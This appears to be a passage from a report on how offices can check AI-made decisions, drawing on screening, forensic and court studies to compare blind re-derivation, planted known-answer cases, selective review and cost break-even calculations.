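Researchers later asked a third reader to settle the disagreements in those records. With that step, blind reading caught 76% of cancers and non-blind reading caught 72.7%. The third reader removed many false recalls but also dismissed some cancers that only one reader had noticed. More than half of the advantage of blinding disappeared. The third reader decided after the fact, and no patient's care depended on the decision, so arbitration in a clinic might go differently.

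These results help explain why the odds of disagreement rose fivefold in firearms casework while cancer detection in England barely changed. The firearms researchers counted disagreements but could not count errors. In England, blinding increased disagreement only slightly, mostly over false alarms, and arbitration then decided which disagreements changed a woman's treatment. Blinding had its largest effect on cancer detection in the Dutch programme, where every disagreement led to action, including false alarms.

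A grant office faces the same choice. Reopening every case in which the reviewer and the AI system disagreed would keep every correct objection, but it would give the senior officer a lot of work. If the senior officer could dismiss objections after a quick look, many of the errors that blind reviewers had found could go uncorrected.

### When one of the readers is an AI

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether radiologists treat an AI's reading differently from a colleague's. They used old mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each case first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists saw the boxes and made the final decision, so the second reading was not blind. In half the cases, they knew whether the boxes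 came from an AI or a person.

When the correctness of the first reading was held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI, mainly because radiologists rejected more of its false alarms. But final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because it raised so many more false alarms. An office could likewise find that its reviewers correct many AI errors only because the AI makes so many.

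The scepticism led the second readers to dismiss 13 correct detections of cancer, all from the AI. Knowing the source made little difference to these dismissals (seven occurred when the radiologists knew it and six when they didn't), although it increased the overall rate at which they corrected errors.

Second readers also found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 cases where the first reader, whether AI or human, had missed it. Some of the cancers that both readers missed may have been hard to see, and the study had no blind group to test this. More than a third of the women in the collection had cancer, which probably made the radiologists more alert than they would be in a clinic.

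The GEMINI study in north-east Scotland comes closer to blind re-derivation and took place during real screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 10,889 women the study followed in 2023. Human readers made the routine decision, including any arbitration, without seeing the AI's assessment. If they decided against recall but the AI's assessment favoured it, two or three senior readers looked at the mammograms again and were shown the regions the AI had flagged as suspicious.

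This happened in 1,345 cases, or 12.4% of the total. The senior readers recalled 55 of those women, and 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra check increased the number found by about a tenth. Four of the 11 cases had already been through human arbitration. In the other seven, the two original readers had agreed there was nothing to investigate.

This is good evidence that comparing separately made decisions can find errors that ordinary review misses. But most of the disagreements did not reveal an error, since the senior readers reviewed about 122 cases for each additional cancer. The exact number of missed cancers is still unknown, because some of the 1,290 women they did not recall could be diagnosed later.

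Many of the disagreements arose because the AI had less information. In 53.6% of the cases that the senior readers dismissed, earlier mammograms showed that the suspicious area had not changed, and the AI could not use those images. A grant office would create the same problem if it gave its AI only this year's application but let reviewers see previous ones. Most of the extra reviews in GEMINI took less than 30 seconds, but a senior officer would need much longer to review a file of invoices.

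The study did not test the reverse check, because the human decision stood whenever the readers wanted to recall a woman and the AI did not. The study therefore shows what an AI can add to human decisions, whereas a grant office wants people to find the AI's mistakes.

### What carries over to written rules

The firearms study provides the strongest reason to hide the verdict as well as the rationale. Trained examiners agreed with a colleague far more often when they knew his conclusion. In ordinary verification at Houston, the second examiner can also see the first one's notes, which partly serve as a rationale. But a screening reader who sees "recall" has read no argument, and the word alone shifted some decisions. Reviewers who see an AI's verdict before its rationale are still exposed to that influence.

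None of these studies compared a conclusion alone with a conclusion and an argument for it, so none measured the additional effect of a fluent rationale. The experiments on evaluators and medical students are better evidence about that effect, even though they took place outside normal work.

Two fingerprint examiners can disagree in good faith about whether a smudge contains enough detail, whereas a senior officer in a grant office can settle most disagreements by checking the invoices. Blind review could therefore prevent more errors under a clear written rule than it does in screening. Where the rule is vague, the senior officer has to make a judgment call much like the fingerprint examiner's.

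A smaller share of disagreements would also be false alarms. Screening found cancer in only about one woman in 100 in the GEMINI study, while the AI systems in the benchmarks were wrong far more often than that. In the earlier example of a system that is wrong in 5% of cases, about one disagreement in three came from an AI error.

Rechecking by the same reviewer produces different results for people and AI systems. Fingerprint examiners corrected or withdrew 70% of their own false exclusions after seven months, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its spacecraft-crew errors every time. An office that can't spare a second person might benefit from having the first one decide the case again much later.

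The person who settles a disagreement should not know who gave which verdict. Status seems to have influenced the outcome in firearms casework, and radiologists dismissed correct findings from an AI. The office's software could show the senior officer two unlabelled verdicts, each with its deciding fact and a reference to the document, and reveal their sources only after the officer decides.

### Planting cases with known answers

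An office that counts only disagreements will not know whether its reviewers are accurate. Forensic laboratories have the same problem because real evidence seldom comes with an answer key, as Undark (2026) puts it in an article on the Houston laboratory. To address this, the Houston laboratory slips mock evidence with known answers into the normal workload.

From 2015 to 2018, its staff completed 861 of these samples across several departments, all satisfactorily. They recognised 51 as tests, sometimes from small details such as handwriting that was too neat on a form or fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory began giving a gift card to anyone who spotted a test and could explain how, and used the explanations to make later samples more realistic.

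Dutch police used a similar method in 2015 and 2016, when they submitted 21 cartridge-case tests to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as real cases. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues report in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* that none of the 53 resulting conclusions was misleading. Three of the researchers also worked on the casework study in which blind examiners often disagreed. Examiners can evidently disagree about the strength of evidence even when few of them point to the wrong gun, although 21 tests are too few to rule out occasional serious errors.

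A perfect score can also reflect easy tests or generous marking. In Houston, a fingerprint-processing sample could count as satisfactory even if the analyst developed no print, as long as they applied the techniques in the right order. If a city plants a copy of the freelancer's file, with new names and the AI system's mistaken approval attached, the reviewer should pass only if they reject the application and record that the client supplied 30% of her income.

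## What the protocols cost and when the gain repays it

Planted files take staff time to prepare. The Houston laboratory spent about $30,000 on supplies for its mock evidence in 2018, nearly all of it on blood tubes for toxicology. The firearms samples cost nothing because staff made them in-house. Hundl and colleagues do not report labour costs, but they suggest that a programme like theirs, which aims to plant samples equal to 5% of each section's cases, needs at least two full-time staff. A grant office can copy old files for free, so almost all of its cost would be labour.

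Blind review of real cases takes more staff time because it adds minutes to every case and requires a senior officer to resolve disagreements. In the earlier example, 95 of the 140 disagreements were false alarms, which also delay correct decisions. A freelancer who has just lost her main income may not be able to wait an extra week.

Reviewers need training too, and they get tired. The law students in the Los Angeles court study trained for 80 minutes and reviewed 12 cases, all in one four-hour session. Nobody measured how fast or accurate they would be after a month of reviewing cases.

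### Measured review times

Worledge and colleagues estimated from the court's weekly cases and attorney hours that Los Angeles court attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a debt case. Law students who annotated the same kind of file for the study, following detailed guidelines, took 14.1 minutes. The court sends its staff up to 30,000 requests from such cases a year. Reviewing them at the students' pace would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000.

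In the experiment, the AI assistant saved students 12.8 seconds per requirement. That implies students took about 49 seconds per requirement without it and 37 with it, or roughly 5.8 and 4.3 minutes for all seven. The unaided students worked from the file alone, as a blind reviewer would, so hiding the AI's output added about a minute and a half per case.

A review that goes beyond the file takes far longer. American states re-examine a sample of about 46,000 food-assistance cases a year. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives a figure of 8.4 hours per case, including three hours on the case record, three and a half on a field investigation and half an hour on an interview. Such a review can uncover income the applicant never reported.

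Medical researchers have compared how long people take to read images when they see findings from an AI or another person from the start and when they first form their own judgement. Fogliato and colleagues expected that forming a judgement first would slow their veterinary radiologists substantially, but it didn't. *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations* reports a randomised trial with specialists who read ultrasound images. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of lung scans in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, from a British lung-screening trial, the findings came from a radiographer rather than an AI.

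*Reading time per image or case*

| Task | Other findings visible from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Fetal ultrasound | 7 seconds (6 with no AI) | 11 seconds |
| Lung scans, pooled studies | 11 seconds less than with no AI | 78 seconds more than with no AI |
| Lung scans, British trial | 6.2 to 8.6 minutes | 7.0 to 12.4 minutes, without ever seeing the findings |

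The pooled figures are very uncertain, and neither differs significantly from zero. In the British trial, all four radiologists were faster when they could see the radiographer's findings, and the difference was significant for three of them.

The GEMINI breast-screening study timed the other part of the work, resolving disagreements. About 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds, and they added 6% to the total reading workload. The times that de Vries and colleagues published imply that the extra reviews took at most about 18 hours per reader, or 100 minutes for each additional cancer found. Readers could dismiss many of the AI's flags quickly but needed longer for the serious ones. They recalled 0.8% of the women whose images took 30 seconds or less to review and 31% of those whose images took more than two minutes.

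None of these times comes from a direct comparison of the three protocols with one another or with rationale-first review. An office could make that comparison by timing a few dozen files under each.

### The break-even rule

An added review pays for itself when:

share of verdicts that are wrong × rise in detection rate × loss per missed error > added cost per case

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 5% wrong. Rationale-first review catches half of the 50 errors, and blind re-derivation catches 90%, or 20 more. Blind re-derivation takes 10 more minutes per case, and the senior officer spends 10 minutes on each of the 140 disagreements. The extra time totals 11,400 minutes, or nine and a half hours for each additional error caught. If staff time costs $40 an hour, the office pays $380 for each one, which is worthwhile if the mistake would have cost it a $2,000 grant.

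All these inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If blind review added only a minute and a half per case, as in the court experiment, catching each further error would take 145 minutes.

Rationale-first review also produces disagreements, so attributing all 140 to blind review overstates the time it adds. If reviewers who saw the rationale raised 15 false alarms in addition to catching the 25 errors, the office would already have 40 disagreements to resolve. Blind review would then add 550 minutes per error.

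The senior officer's mistakes matter more. Suppose he resolves 90% of disagreements correctly under both protocols. Rationale-first review then leaves 29 wrong decisions, and blind re-derivation leaves 19, half of which are correct AI verdicts that he wrongly overturned. The office spends 11,000 minutes to prevent 10 wrong decisions, or more than 18 hours for each. Better documents or clearer guidance for the senior officer could therefore be a more efficient improvement than giving the reviewers more time.

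Reviews of American disability benefits illustrate the rule. By law, the Social Security Administration has to check at least half of the states' new approvals before they take effect. It reviewed 358,000 decisions in the 2024 fiscal year for $74 million, including the cost of appeals, or about $207 each, according to its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. The reviews changed about 1.6% of the decisions, and the agency expects 0.9% of all those reviewed to stay changed after appeals. Each lasting change saves the federal government roughly $290,000 over the person's lifetime, so the expected saving is about $2,600 per review (0.9% of $290,000), some 12 times the cost.

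So a review that seldom finds anything can still be worth its cost if the mistakes are expensive. But these reviews check decisions by people, and the savings are relative to no review at all, so they do not show whether blinding would be worth its extra cost. The agency also reviews only favourable decisions and counts only money that the government saves, so wrongly refusing the freelancer a grant would count as costing the city nothing. Unless an office puts its own value on the harm to her, the rule will lead it to look only for wrong approvals.

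### When the AI system improves

A better AI system leaves fewer errors to find, but the reviewers still have to read every file. The next table varies only the system's error rate in the 1,000-case example.

| AI verdicts wrong | Disagreements | Further errors caught | Staff time per further error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 260 | 80 | 2.6 hours |
| 10% | 180 | 40 | 4.9 hours |
| 5% | 140 | 20 | 9.5 hours |
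| 2% | 116 | 8 | 23 hours |
| 1% | 108 | 4 | 46 hours |
| 0.5% | 104 | 2 | 92 hours |

At $40 an hour, preventing the loss of a $2,000 grant is barely worthwhile if 1% of verdicts are wrong, and it costs more than the grant if 0.5% are wrong.

The table may exaggerate the increase because it assumes rationale-first review always catches half of the errors, but reviewers who almost never find a mistake may stop looking. If rationale-first reviewers caught nothing at an error rate of 1%, blind re-derivation would catch nine further errors instead of four, at about 20 hours each.

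Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that keeping reviewers attentive becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that an organisation may then rationally prefer to rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even to use a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

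Suppose an office pays a bonus for each correct decision, and the AI system is wrong in 5% of cases. A reviewer who accepts everything earns the bonus 95% of the time, so careful checking can increase his pay only in the other 5%. If the error rate falls to 1%, the bonus has to be five times as large to make the same effort worthwhile.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes can slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because the AI got most of the checked cases right.

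Their solution is to plant cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and pay a bonus to reviewers who catch the error. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the office plants. If an office plants errors in 5% of cases, a careless reviewer will miss those bonuses even if the AI makes almost no mistakes of its own. As in Houston, the planted cases have to look real.

The proofs assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort, but many officers would also hate to refuse someone wrongly. The design of a bonus scheme also matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which 180 people classified images with AI advice. Dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, but static ones encouraged people to game the scheme.

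Blind re-derivation has an advantage here, because a reviewer can't copy a verdict he hasn't seen. He could still enter "approve" every time without opening the file, and if the AI system approves 80% of applications, he would agree with it 80% of the time. Requiring him to record the fact that decided each case makes this much harder.

### Reviewing fewer cases

An office that can't afford to re-derive every case blind has several ways to choose which cases or facts to check.

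Checking a random tenth of cases takes a tenth of the work and finds a tenth of the errors, so the work per error found stays the same. The other nine-tenths of the errors go through, regardless of how confident the AI system was or how well it argued. In return, the office gets a rough estimate of its error rate. If reviewers find five errors in 100 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

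If an AI system's confidence is informative, the cases it is unsure about will have a higher error rate, so reviewers who check those cases will do less work for each error they find. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this on content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether an AI's verdict was right, based on the probabilities the AI gave to possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. They then sent the verdicts that seemed likely to be wrong to a person.

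One paper assumes that a human review costs 64% as much as a missed error. On a set of text posts, it reports that GPT-4o mini cost $38 with the paper's method, which sent 148 of about 900 verdicts to people. Trusting every verdict cost $127, and using the best simple confidence threshold cost $132.

The saving is probably much smaller than this, because the published formula counts each caught error twice, first leaving it out of the losses and then subtracting the loss it would have caused. If each loss is counted once, the method would cost about $120 and the simple threshold more than $200. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, it saves money only if the verdict has at least a 64% chance of being wrong, and few methods can pick out errors that precisely. A grant office should find it easier to break even, because ten minutes of an officer's time costs under $7 and a wrong grant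 costs far more.

Bachar and colleagues also assume that human reviewers never make mistakes. On a harder set of videos, their method cost more than trusting every verdict for two of the nine AI models, even by the published formula.

Confident errors go through without review, as most of the correctable ones did in Xu and colleagues' test. A written rationale may make this worse. When Bachar and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering, the models became more confident but no better at recognising their own errors, so the researchers left that reasoning out of their method. Writing a rationale for a wrong verdict may therefore make an AI system confident enough that the verdict is not reviewed.

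Reserving blind review for high-stakes cases directs it to the decisions where a missed error would cause the most loss. This selection doesn't depend on the AI system recognising its own mistakes, so a blind reviewer still sees a high-stakes case when the AI's error is confident and well argued. The same error in a low-stakes case goes through without review.

The American disability reviews saved more where more money was at stake. Reviewing disability insurance approvals saved $14 for every dollar spent, while reviewing approvals for Supplemental Security Income, which supports people with little money, saved $3.30. An office that ranked cases by the money at risk would therefore put the poorest applicants last, although a wrong refusal might harm them most. It could instead rank cases by how much a wrong decision would harm the applicant.

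The reviewer could check only the deciding fact, the client's share of the freelancer's income. If this took about as long as the unaided law students spent on one requirement, it would add less than a minute per case. Page references could reduce the time further. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which highlighting the relevant passages of legal complaints saved 206 law students 30% of their time with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries saved no time.

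This method misses errors about any fact the reviewer doesn't check, such as the laid-off office worker's severance pay. It also fails to catch a well-argued error if the reviewer uses the rationale instead of the rule to choose which fact to check.

**A second AI system first.** A second AI system could decide every case blind, and people could review only the cases where the two systems disagree. If the second system errs in 10% of cases and the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the earlier table gives 114 disagreements per 1,000 cases, including 32 of the first system's 50 errors. At 10 minutes per disagreement, people would spend about 36 minutes per error found, a small fraction of the time needed if they re-derived every case.

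The 18 errors that both systems make are accepted without being flagged as doubtful. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* tested two AI models on 321 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The models agreed on 257 answers, 13 of which were wrong. A person who checked only the 64 disagreements would have missed all 13.

Using a different model for the second system should help somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that the defects found by two AI reviewers overlapped by 52.2% when the reviewers were the same model and by 37% to 46% when they were different models. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports only small gains from passing cases from one kind of AI judge to another, because the judges made so many of the same errors.

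People could also check the cases on which the two systems agree. In the example with 18 shared errors, re-deriving all 886 of those cases would take about 10 hours per error found, even if the reviewers' mistakes were independent of the systems'. A blind sample of 100 would take about 17 hours, not counting time spent resolving disagreements, and would contain about two errors. That is a lot of time to correct two decisions, but without the sample the office could not estimate how many errors its two AI systems share.
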